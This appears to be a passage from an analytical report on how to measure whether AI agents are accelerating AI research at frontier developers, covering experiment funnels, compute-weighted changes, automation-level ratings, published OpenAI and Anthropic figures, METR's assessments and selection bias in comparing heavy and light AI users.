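| Shipped | 2 | 2 | 1.00 times | 33% | 29% |

The team is three times as fast when measured by experiments launched, 17% faster by changes adopted, and no faster by what it shipped. All three figures are accurate, so a company could shape readers' impressions by choosing which one to publish.

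In the two columns on the right, most survival rates barely moved, but the share of completed experiments that changed a decision fell from 25% to 11%. One possible reason is that the people who read results have no more time than before, in which case many of the 330 completed experiments will have no verdict. Another is that agents are trying many variations on the same ideas. Shi and colleagues saw this in the chip design tasks, where an idea's fourth and later tries made up 36% of experiments but brought only 10% of the real gain. The tracker would show which explanation is right.

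A falling survival rate doesn't necessarily mean that compute is being wasted. The team launched 33 experiments per adopted change before and 86 after. If the new experiments are the same size as the old ones, each adopted change now uses 2.6 times as much compute. But agents make it practical to run many small tests where a person would have run one big one. If the average experiment now uses a third of the compute, total compute is unchanged and compute per adopted change has fallen by 14%. The funnel should therefore have a second column showing the compute used at each stage.

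Delay distorts the lower rows. The two results that shipped in the second quarter probably came from experiments launched well before it, when the team had no agents. A fairer comparison would follow all 600 experiments launched in that quarter, and the earlier 200, until each has been adopted, dropped or forgotten, but this takes a year or so. The increase from six adopted changes to seven could also easily be luck, so the number of milestones matters a lot when designing a study.

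In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Prime Intellect, a company that trains models and builds tools for AI research, let two coding agents work for two weeks on a version of the speedrun where the aim is to use as few training steps as possible. The agents launched about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 processor hours. Their best result was 2,930 steps, 2% better than the human baseline of 2,990. Counting launches makes this look like far more research than the final record does. In one phase Prime Intellect accepted only new ideas, and none of them beat the baseline.

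### Negative results and abandoned runs

An experiment that rules out an idea can be worth as much as one that confirms it, because it saves others from trying the idea. A funnel that counts only improvements would give no credit to a researcher who stopped a million-dollar run that was going to fail. Such results belong in the decisive stage, since stopping a project is a decision.

But many failed experiments don't rule anything out. Prime Intellect found that its agents often tested a new optimiser without first retuning basic settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each training step. As a result, the agents dropped promising ideas early. For example, they gave up on an optimiser called SOAP in the first round, but by the fourth and last round both agents' best recipes included a version of it. It would therefore have been a mistake to count "SOAP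 doesn't help" as a finding after the first round.

Shi and colleagues set a sensible standard for ideas that the evidence contradicts. They give credit only if the agent then repairs the idea, so that a later run succeeds, or states why it failed, not just that it did. They don't count contradictions that the agent traced to a broken run. A company might also check that the experiment was big enough to detect a gain worth having, since a test that can only detect gains of 10% or more can't rule out one of 3%.

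The reason a run ended early should be recorded when it stops, because people are unlikely to remember it later. Petra's four crashed jobs were faults. Other runs stop because the early results are clearly bad or because the team has moved on. If the researcher set the stopping rule beforehand, a run that stops on bad results should count as completed, since it answered its question. Codex, one of Prime Intellect's agents, sometimes stopped runs before the learning rate had finished coming down, which is too early to judge them. Those runs should count as abandoned, even though they may be logged as failures.

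All of these runs belong in the count of launched runs. The speedrun's list omits them, and METR cites this survivorship bias as one reason the list is hard to interpret.

### Weighting by size

Counting treats every adopted change as equal, and the speedrun shows how far that is from the truth. One remedy is to weight each change by the computing power it saves. Chan and colleagues propose tracking AI progress in this way, by how much less compute developers need each year for the same benchmark score. If half as much will do, compute efficiency has doubled. The same idea gives a size for a single change:

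size = log₂(compute needed before ÷ compute needed after), at equal performance

A change that halves the compute has size 1, and one that saves 10% has size 0.15. Sizes are logarithmic because savings multiply. Ten changes that each save 10% leave 35% of the original compute, so adding their sizes gives the right total, but adding their percentages doesn't.

Suppose the six changes that the team adopted before it had agents saved 20%, 10%, 5%, 5%, 3% and 2% of compute, and the seven it adopted afterwards saved 10%, 5%, 5%, 3%, 3%, 2% and 2%. The first set saves 38% in total, for a size of 0.70, and the second saves 27%, for a size of 0.45. The team adopted 17% more changes once it had agents, but their total size was 36% smaller.

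The formula only works if both recipes can reach the same level of performance, but some of the best changes let a model do something that the old recipe couldn't do with any amount of compute. Many safety improvements save no compute, so the formula would give them a size of zero or less.

The definition of compute also matters. Chan and colleagues count arithmetic operations, but a good part of the speedrun's progress came from code that does the same operations faster. For training a model like GPT-2, which OpenAI first trained in 2019, METR cites estimates of a 707-fold speed-up on fixed hardware and a 75-fold fall in cost. Andrej Karpathy, whose code the speedrun started from, compared the original bill of about $43,000 with the $73 he now needed, and Willison (2026) quotes him calling this a 600-fold reduction.

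**Small tests can misjudge the size of a gain.** Companies test most changes on small models, because they can't afford to train a frontier model twice to see what one change did. METR points to research showing that the biggest efficiency gains come from innovations whose benefits grow with scale, and small tests will understate those. Muon saved 21% of the training time in the speedrun, less than the 30% saved by moving to a new programming tool, but other companies later used Muon for models as large as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. *Modded-NanoGPT* says some of the contest's tricks are unlikely to work at scale. Its main evidence that others do is a version from October 2024, which trained a model twelve times as large for $233 instead of $576, cutting the cost by a factor of 2.5. The gain was larger on the original small model, where the code from that date was at least 3.4 times as fast as the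 starting point.

Changes also overlap. If two fix the same inefficiency, the second will seem to save almost nothing. Prime Intellect dealt with this by removing one component at a time from the finished recipe and measuring the effect. Some components were harmful, and removing them improved the record by about 20 steps, a third of the agents' final lead over the human baseline.

The speedrun's AI-credited records show that weights also need a fair comparison group. *Aster* (2026), which describes one of the AI systems involved, puts the gains from three such records at 0.9%, 1.3% and 1.6%. These three make up 4% of all 77 records but only about 1% of the total speed-up on a log scale, because they came late, when everybody's gains were small. Among the 49 records from September 2025 onwards, when the first of them appeared, they account for roughly 6% of both the count and the speed-up.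 METR graded the records by how original the ideas were and also found the AI-credited ones much like other recent records.

### Task lists and automation levels

Another approach is to measure how much of the work AI does. Economists often do this with O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. Its description of computer scientists is too vague to be much help with AI research, so Epoch AI published its own list of tasks, *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, in June 2026. The list has six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Each phase has subcategories, and those under "run", for example, cover monitoring runs, maintaining hardware and keeping models available to users. The subcategories contain more than sixty tasks in total. Epoch AI split a task in two whenever AI seemed likely to automate the parts at very different times.

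It then rated how far current AI automates each task on a scale from 0 to 5 (often written AL0 to AL5, for automation level).

| Level | Name | What AI does |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | Nothing useful |
| AL1 | Marginal | Helps now and then with looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text |
| AL2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person does most of it and reviews everything |
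| AL3 | Collaborates | Does large pieces under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and fits the pieces together |
| AL4 | Leads | Completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| AL5 | Autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

A rating on this scale isn't a milestone, because it describes how people work, not what the work produced. On Wednesday an agent watched Petra's runs for eleven hours. That might rate AL4 for monitoring, and the rating would be the same whether or not the filter helped. In the funnel above, every task could move up a level while the number of adopted changes stayed at six. Anthropic's 26% figure isn't a milestone either, for the same reason.

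Ratings also depend on how the list is drawn up. If AI leads 12 tasks out of 60, the share is 20%. Splitting one of those 12 into four smaller tasks raises the share to 15 out of 63, or 24%, even though the work hasn't changed. Epoch AI calls its own ratings quite subjective and expects the list to change. Some tasks might disappear, such as writing memos, which AI systems may not need to send each other. If future systems do research in ways that don't resemble human work, the list could fail to capture the change.

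The scale is more useful when attached to milestones than when used in place of them. For every adopted change, a developer could record the automation level of each main task behind it. The developer could then check whether changes save as much compute when AI led the analysis as when it only assisted, a comparison that requires both the ratings and the milestones.

### The automated research intern

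In September 2026 OpenAI reported that it had an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn for that month. This looks very much like a milestone, though OpenAI judged its success "according to our measurements". It uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

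The announcement has a date, but it fails most of the other tests. OpenAI wrote the definition, chose the measurements and judged the result. The definition includes no required success rate and no limit on how much help the system may have. OpenAI reported that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. That is consistent with "under human direction", but another company could call the system an assistant based on the same figures. In the speedrun, by contrast, the target and rules are public and anyone with eight H100s can rerun the code.

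Reaching the goal is also a one-off event, so it can't show whether research is getting faster. It shows what a system can do, whether or not anyone has used that system to improve a model. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Outsiders could check whether OpenAI had met it if the company published the tasks and a passing score beforehand and let someone else grade the results.

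## What have frontier developers measured and published so far?

OpenAI published its research intern claim alongside data on how its researchers use agents. Since June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic have each released several sets of internal figures, METR has reported on Anthropic after working inside the company, and Google has disclosed how much of its code AI writes. The table shows where the main disclosures fall on the chain from AI use through activity and output to better models.

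| Published | Developer | What it measured | Place in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, April 2025 | Google | Share of new code that AI writes | Activity |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Share of merged code that Claude writes, and code per engineer | Activity |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Success of agent sessions | Between activity and output |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Staff estimates of their own uplift | Use to output, by guess |
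| August to November 2026 | Anthropic, and METR at Anthropic | How much faster the models improve | Outcome |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Spending on agents and their running time | Use |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Experiments per experimenter | Activity |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Success on researchers' tasks | Between activity and output |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Share of research work that Claude leads | Who does the work |
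| November 2026 | OpenAI | Updated agent use, and gains in model capability | Use and outcome |

None of the measures in the table covers the output stage, meaning research results that held up. Task success comes closest, but an agent can complete every task in an experiment that produces no such result.

### How much AI the researchers use

In late March 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI used about $14 of AI a day, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz, who took the number from OpenAI's September data. By mid-August the median was over $600, and by October it was $2,400, about 170 times the March figure.

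OpenAI ranked its researchers by how much they used agents to find the median. It counts anyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. It calculates spending at list prices, so some of the 170-fold increase may come from staff switching to more expensive models rather than using more tokens.

Measuring running time avoids the price problem. Until June 2026, all the agents in OpenAI's research organisation together ran for fewer hours than its people worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per human workday. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described this as agents producing more than three days of research output for each day a person works, but the figure counts only running time, which includes waiting. By that measure, the Wednesday that Petra's agent spent mostly waiting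 would count as 1.4 workdays.

OpenAI also tracked how many researchers ran four or more agents at once, and Tunguz puts the typical researcher at four. OpenAI used each person's daily peak and included agents that other agents had started. A researcher who launches one agent that briefly calls three helpers therefore counts as running four, despite managing only one.

Anthropic's nearest equivalent is a count of agents. Mint reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. This count can't be compared with OpenAI's 3.1 without knowing how many people the agents worked for.

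### Code and experiments

Before Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%. Anthropic counts the lines merged into production that it can trace to Claude. It considers this figure conservative because its tracing has gaps and the remaining lines include code that other software generated automatically. Anthropic's leaders have publicly said 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code, much of which never reaches production.

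The same post reported the eightfold rise in code merged per engineer, which allows a rough check of the 80% figure. If an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and merges 800 now, and Claude wrote 80% of them, Claude didn't write the other 160. That is 60% more than the engineer merged in 2024, which is hard to believe of people who mostly direct and review. At a share of 87.5%, the remainder would be 100 lines, the same as in 2024. So the true share is probably well above 80%, as Anthropic suggests, unless automatically generated code has grown a lot.

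The baseline for the eightfold figure is also a little unclear. Anthropic compares today's engineers with those of 2021 to 2025 in its introduction, but with those of 2024 in the main text. Code per engineer was flat until the end of 2024 and started climbing in 2025, so including 2025 raises the baseline. If engineers merged twice as much code in 2025 as in earlier years, eight times the 2024 level would be 6.7 times the 2021 to 2025 average.

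Anthropic said the multiple overstates the productivity gain but didn't say by how much. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, tried to work out what it implies for research. He assumed that each line is as good and as concise as lines written before 2025 and applied several standard economic models, all of which gave an uplift above two from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagree with him, and Claude checked the maths but no second person did.

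One textbook model shows where a result like this can come from. Suppose research output depends on code and on everything else, such as planning and reading results, and that a shortage of one can be partly made up with more of the other. If coding accounts for a share *a* of the work, and only the amount of code changes, then

uplift = (growth in useful code)^*a*

| Growth in useful code | Coding is a third of the work | Coding is half | Coding is 60% |
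|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 4 times | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 2 times | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

Eight times as much useful code gives an uplift of at least two in every column. If each research result needed a fixed amount of code, the uplift would be eight, because the extra code would be useful only if there were eight times as many results. These figures assume that all the extra code is useful. If agents write four lines where a person would have written one, useful code has only doubled, and the uplift in the first column is 1.3. Anthropic counted only lines of code, so its data can't show how much useful code has grown.

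Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. In April 2025 he put the share at well over 30%. These figures cover the whole company, including people who work on maps and email, so they are weak evidence about the researchers who build Google's models. They also predate most of the change at Anthropic, whose share rose from single digits to over 80% in fifteen months.

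Any measure of AI's share of code also becomes less sensitive to progress as the share approaches 100%. A rise from 30% to 40% means AI goes from writing 0.43 lines for each human line to 0.67, while a rise from 80% to 90% means it goes from four lines to nine. A company can also raise the share without producing any more code, if its staff write less by hand.

OpenAI reported that its researchers contribute code faster, in addition to the record number of experiments described earlier. It expects the tasks AI does worst to take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks.

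The same post also reports a decline in requests for help. Researchers used to ask other teams to troubleshoot their experiments, either in a chat channel or at office hours. The number of posts in one of the main channels fell during 2026, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions didn't move to another channel run by people. Several teams saw attendance at their office hours decline, and one stopped holding them, though Kahn wrote that several had stopped. The decline is good evidence that agents have replaced some human support, because researchers have no reason to stop asking colleagues for help unless they get it somewhere else or no longer need it. It doesn't show how much time that saved.

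### How often agents finish the job

Both companies have published success rates for their own staff's work, each using an AI system as the judge, but they define success differently. Anthropic counts a session as successful only if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. OpenAI counts a task as successful even if a person stepped in along the way, and reports those interventions separately. The earlier figure of more than half for four-to-eight-hour tasks comes from that intervention data.

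The difference could be large. If agents attempted 100 long tasks and completed 60, of which 35 needed a correction, OpenAI's method would give a success rate of 60% and Anthropic's would give 25%. Both rates are correct, but a reader who compared the two companies' charts would conclude that OpenAI's agents were more than twice as good.

Anthropic sorted sessions into four levels of difficulty, from trivial tasks to open-ended problems where the engineer doesn't know what the answer looks like. On open-ended problems, Claude's success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic warns that the rate can shift in the short term when people hand over different kinds of work. It also reports that staff correct or take over from Claude less and less often, including on the hardest tasks. This supports the upward trend in success, but the two measures overlap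 because a session with corrections can't count as a success.

OpenAI found that success rates generally rose between January and July 2026 at several levels of difficulty, based on its estimates of how long a person would need. It left out any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), however, Ramez Naam interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

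An overall success rate can stay flat while agents improve, because people give better agents harder work. Suppose that in January an agent completes 80% of routine tasks and 40% of hard ones, and three quarters of its tasks are routine, so its overall rate is 70%. By July it completes 90% of routine tasks and 60% of hard ones, but two thirds of its tasks are now hard, so its overall rate is still 70%. Sorting tasks by how long a person would take partly corrects for this, though two four-hour tasks can differ a lot in difficulty. A change in the mix of tasks could also hide a real slowdown, if people learned to give agents only the tasks the agents were good at. Publishing the mix alongside the success rate would help with both problems.

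Anthropic also ran tests with fixed tasks, which don't have this problem. It gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic advises against treating the 52-fold result as a real training speed-up, because it depends on how slow the starting code was.

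A second test used real research sessions from January to March 2026. Anthropic found 129 moments where a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction, showed a model only what came before, and asked it for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step was better than the researcher's. The best model in November 2025 did better 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April. But Anthropic had picked these moments because the researchers chose poorly. On 127 moments when the researcher's choice was strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. The improvement from 51% to 64% is more useful than either figure alone, since both models were tested on the same moments.

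Both tests show what Claude can do when asked, but neither records its use. A company could have a model this good that its researchers hardly used.

### Who leads the work

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development, the figure that got the most attention. It comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index. To build the index, Anthropic sampled 20% of its staff in each week of July and drew about 15,000 tasks from their work. According to Mint, the records included Slack messages and other internal documents, which raises privacy questions for the staff sampled. Anthropic sorted the tasks into a fixed set of 542 categories, and Claude rated them on Epoch AI's scale of automation levels.

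The 26% is the share of work at level AL4 ("leads"), up from below 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 ("collaborates") or above, and Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

Freezing the categories was a good decision because it stops the company from raising its share by splitting tasks, but a list based on July's work will slowly go out of date. The index won't include any new kind of research that agents make possible in, say, 2027, and it will keep counting any of the 542 kinds of work that people stop doing.

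Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of any standard method. Anthropic compared Claude's ratings with employees' ratings and found an exact match 59% of the time, while two employees matched each other only 35% of the time.

Claude agreed with employees 59% of the time, more often than employees agreed with each other (35%), but 59% is only slightly better than chance because most of the work falls into two levels. The published totals are roughly 26% at AL4, 65% at AL3 and 9% at lower levels. Two raters who assigned levels at random in those proportions would agree about 50% of the time (0.26² + 0.65² + 0.09²). The employees' 35% is below that, which means their ratings must have been spread more widely over the scale than the published totals are. This is only a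 rough check, because the tasks that employees rated may have differed from the whole set, but it suggests that staff don't agree on what "leads" means.

This matters less for the trend. If the same model rates February's work and August's with the same bias, much of the bias will affect both, and turning 1% into 26% would take a very large change in bias. It matters a lot for the level, because most of the work sits at AL3 and a small shift in the rater's boundary between "collaborates" and "leads" would move many tasks across it. A second company using the same scale with a different rating model could easily get 15% or 40% for the same work.

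Anthropic released two other sets of figures with the index, one on how it monitors its agents and one on how it splits compute by purpose. In one week of July, safety work used about 6% of the compute for AI research and development, and about 12% of the compute for the AI-driven part of that research and development. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj notes Anthropic's caution that some safety research takes a lot of time but little compute. Anthropic plans to keep publishing these measurements and to bring in outside evaluators to check key figures.

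### What staff say when asked

The cheapest way to estimate uplift is a survey, and Anthropic has run several. They differ a great deal in quality.

Anthropic used one of the weakest measurements to support a safety argument. In its February 2026 Risk Report, it argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research, based partly on a survey of 16 staff about how they used the model. Anthropic published only a summary of the answers, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR reviewed the argument in May and found it inadequate. It criticised the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one person's missing answer as a "no".

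Even if all 16 people had been chosen at random and had said that the model couldn't do some kind of work, up to 17% of all staff could still think that it could, with 95% confidence. Dropping the missing answer raises this to 18%, so the miscount hardly changes the statistics. The missing answer still matters because a person may skip a question when their true answer is "sort of" and the options are too coarse to express that. METR recommended finer options, a larger sample, different framing, and other kinds of evidence that would give earlier warning.

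METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's original report.

The March poll, in which 130 research staff reported a median of four times the output, was better because it had eight times as many respondents and a clearer question. Anthropic still suspects that many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

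By October, staff with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. These numbers came from informal Slack polls. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR called them very weak evidence, because respondents put in little effort and one person's productivity gain isn't the whole company's. Comparing March's estimate of 4 times with October's 12 is also unreliable, because both the tools and the care with which Anthropic asked had changed.

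Even if every answer were accurate, a 12-fold gain per person could mean a much smaller gain for the company. By Amdahl's law, speeding up 55% of the work 12-fold and leaving the rest unchanged makes the whole about twice as fast. The polls asked about people's own work, which doesn't include waiting for compute to become free or for another team to make a decision.

The surveys agree on the direction of the effect. Nobody has published a staff survey at a frontier developer in which people said that AI slowed them down. But this is weak support for any particular estimate of the speedup, because people who like a tool tend to overstate how much it helps, and people who work at an AI company have more reason than most to like AI tools.

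### Are the models improving twice as fast?

The threshold of dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, described earlier, requires a doubling in the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI. Between August and November 2026, Anthropic and METR published several estimates close to a factor of two.

| When | Source | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's Risk Report, public version | Research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet by a factor of 2 |
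| August | The same report, private version | Just below 2, and plausibly above it overall |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5, with no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI |
| Before November | System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 |
| November | METR, growth in benchmark scores | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| November | METR, overall judgement | About 2, and possibly 1.3 or 3 |

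The gap between the public and private August versions is awkward. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported the public message that the work wasn't yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI. METR, which had read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, treats this gap as the main story. In Anthropic's defence, it also wrote in the private version that its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But readers of the public version learned only that the acceleration was below two, not how close it was.

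The figures for September and later are based mostly on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. An analyst plots each model's score against its date, fits one line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, and divides the second slope by the first. In one of Anthropic's fits, the slope for eight models up to Claude Opus 4.6 was about 13.6 points a year, so a doubling would bring it to about 27 points a year.

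With so few models, the estimate depends on which ones are included. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, which is about five months of progress at the old rate, while Claude Opus 4.7 was only one point above it. The estimate in the Haiku 5.5 card was 1.7, and METR's is higher because it included models that Anthropic had trained but not released. The newsletter thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at the public models could still claim that Mythos was a one-off jump, but that the internal models, which outsiders can't see, make this claim hard to maintain.

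METR tried other reasonable analyses and got results from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives two possible explanations from METR for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration comes from that error.

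METR also warned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks whose results are easy to check. METR's baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025, is another weak point, since METR noted that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained earlier rate. If that rate was 20% faster than METR's baseline, a ratio of 1.9 would fall to 1.6. However, METR said the acceleration could turn out larger if AI automates more of the research.

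The sources also differ on what has to double. Benzinga's account of the August report describes the speed of Anthropic's research compared with the same research without AI. METR's 1.9 measures how fast model scores rise compared with the past, whatever the cause. The Opus 5.5 card refers to acceleration due to AI. These quantities could differ even if each were measured perfectly.

The choice changes how close METR's estimate is to the threshold. METR credits AI with 80% of the extra 0.9 in its total of 1.9, which gives 1.7 from AI alone. If the policy requires AI by itself to double the rate, METR's central estimate falls short, and the total would have to reach 2.25 to qualify. If the policy requires a doubling that is mostly due to AI, 1.9 is nearly enough, and the gap is well within the margin of error. Cotra thought the threshold had already been crossed, and Anthropic thought in early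 November that it might be about to cross it, based on much the same evidence.

METR's inquiry was the largest on public record. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it. They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment apart from free tokens, which they used mostly to analyse data. People at Anthropic told them that AI sped up research mainly by assisting researchers, and that fully autonomous contributions were likely to matter more soon. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it too.

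Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He wrote that AI was speeding up the research, but that it was hard to say exactly how much. He defended the redactions, arguing that a public account of what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him promising Anthropic's own analysis, including its position against the policy, within weeks.

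### Has anyone published the join?

No frontier developer has published usage records joined to research milestones by person or by project. Developers have published only separate trends. OpenAI's September post shows that spending, running time and experiments all rose between January and August, but company-wide charts can't show whether the people who spent more ran more experiments. OpenAI gave the spending of its median and 90th-percentile researchers. A simple version of the join would also report how many experiments researchers at each spending level completed and how many of their changes entered a core training run.

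The closest published examples of linking AI use to research milestones are single projects that Anthropic described in June. In one, agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute. Anthropic therefore reported usage, cost and results for one project, along with a human comparison. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

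In the other project, which had a more ordinary goal, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The result is solid, but the four-year figure is one person's guess. Anthropic also says nobody would have done the work without Claude, so Claude didn't save four years of labor. Companies choose which projects to write about, so successes like these give no information about projects where agents used as much compute and found nothing.

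Anthropic already has much of the data needed to link AI use to research milestones. Its monitoring systems process every action that agents take on its main platform, more than a billion decisions in August alone. The data METR saw included spending on agents over time, code and pull requests for the company and some research teams, surveys of uplift by team, and, according to thezvi, "attribution of progress to specific staff". That attribution could be matched with how much AI each of those people used, but if Anthropic has done this, it hasn't published the result.

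## Do heavy AI users achieve more because of AI?

If a frontier developer published its linked records of AI use and research milestones, they would probably show that the people who use AI the most also produce the most results. That pattern can appear even when AI has no effect on anyone's output.

Suppose a research organisation employs 200 people. A hundred are strong researchers who each produce four results a quarter, and the other hundred each produce two. AI makes no difference to anyone's output. But the strong researchers adopt new tools sooner, so 80 of them are heavy users, compared with 20 of the others.

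| | Strong researchers | Other researchers | Results in total | Results per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 80 | 20 | 360 | 3.6 |
| Light users | 20 | 80 | 240 | 2.4 |

In this example, heavy users achieve 50% more than light users. Every log entry and milestone is correct, so better linkage wouldn't help. If managers attributed the difference to AI and got all the light users to use it heavily, the organisation would still produce 600 results a quarter.

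Statisticians call this selection, because the researchers sorted themselves into the two groups. Such groups can differ greatly to begin with. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company and found that early adopters of AI coding tools were nearly two standard deviations more productive than their colleagues before they adopted the tools. If output followed a bell curve, the average early adopter would have been ahead of about 97% of the others.

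Microsoft's data show a similar but weaker pattern. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, followed the company's engineers as they gained access to Copilot CLI, a coding agent from GitHub, which Microsoft owns. Engineers who had been creating two or more pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of trying the agent than engineers who had created none. Among those who tried it, the first group also had 31% higher odds of using it on at least five of their first 14 days.

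### What differs between heavy and light users

In an AI developer's research organisation, at least five factors could raise both AI use and results.

| Factor | Why it raises AI use | Why it raises results |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Strong researchers learn new tools early and have more ideas to try | They would produce more anyway |
| Role | Engineers do more of the coding that agents are good at | Merged code and completed runs pile up faster than research decisions |
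| Project stage | A project near its end needs many runs, fixes and charts | Results arrive near the end |
| Share of compute | More running jobs give agents more to watch | More experiments finish |
| Early access to new models | The newest models can take on more work | Companies may give them first to their strongest teams |

The last factor affects some figures that developers have already published. The Anthropic staff who reported being 12 times as productive were those with access to its most capable internal model, and nothing suggests that Anthropic chose them at random.

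AI use also clusters in teams. Engineers at Microsoft had more than three times the odds of trying Copilot CLI in a given week if over a quarter of the people under their manager's manager had recently used it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues can't tell whether people copied each other or similar people work together. Either way, comparing heavy and light users partly means comparing teams with different projects and budgets.

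Confounding can also hide a real benefit. Someone stuck on a hard bug may run agents for days and produce nothing, while a colleague whose experiment worked the first time hardly needs them. If enough heavy use comes from people who are stuck, heavy users could appear to achieve no more than others even if AI helps everyone.

### Busy periods and well-chosen tasks

A coming model release, like any deadline, raises everyone's AI use and results together. Good results can also lead to more AI use. If Petra's filter works, she gets approval for a larger run, which needs agents to monitor it. An analyst who sees only monthly totals would find that her agent hours and results rose in the same month, and might credit the agents with the filter's earlier success.

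Researchers also choose which tasks to give to AI. Suppose a team has ten routine tasks that take an hour each and ten hard ones that take five hours each, with or without AI. The team gives agents eight of the routine tasks and two of the hard ones. The AI-assisted tasks then take 1.8 hours on average and the others 4.2, so AI seems to cut the time by more than half even though it saved no time. He and colleagues treat their comparisons between pull requests labelled as AI-written and other pull requests as correlations only, because they suspect that developers may use AI for the safer changes.

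### Adding controls

The usual first remedy is a regression that includes the suspected confounder:

results = a + b × heavy use + c × skill

Here *b* is the gap in results between heavy and light users of equal skill. In the 200-person example, an analyst who knew exactly which researchers were strong would get *b* = 0, because strong researchers produce four results and the others two, whether or not they use AI heavily.

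But no company has an exact record of skill. Suppose the analyst uses managers' ratings instead, and the ratings put 80% of people in the right group.

| | Heavy users, results per person | Light users, results per person | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 3.60 | 2.40 | 1.20 |
| Rated strong | 3.88 | 3.00 | 0.88 |
| Rated not strong | 3.00 | 2.12 | 0.88 |

Controlling for skill ratings that are right four times out of five removes only about a quarter of the false gap, because heavy users are still more likely to be skilled than light users with the same rating. Controlling for seniority therefore gives little reassurance, since seniority is a rougher guide to skill than these hypothetical ratings.

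Controls can also remove part of the real effect. If agents help a researcher produce good small experiments, and managers reward her with more compute, that extra compute is one way AI raised her output. An analyst who compares only people with equal compute misses that gain. It is safer to control for conditions before anyone's heavy use began, such as last year's compute allocation.

### Comparing people with themselves

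An analyst can avoid rating anyone's skill by comparing each researcher's heavy weeks with the same researcher's light weeks:

log(expected results of person *i* in week *t*) = aᵢ + wₜ + b × useᵢₜ

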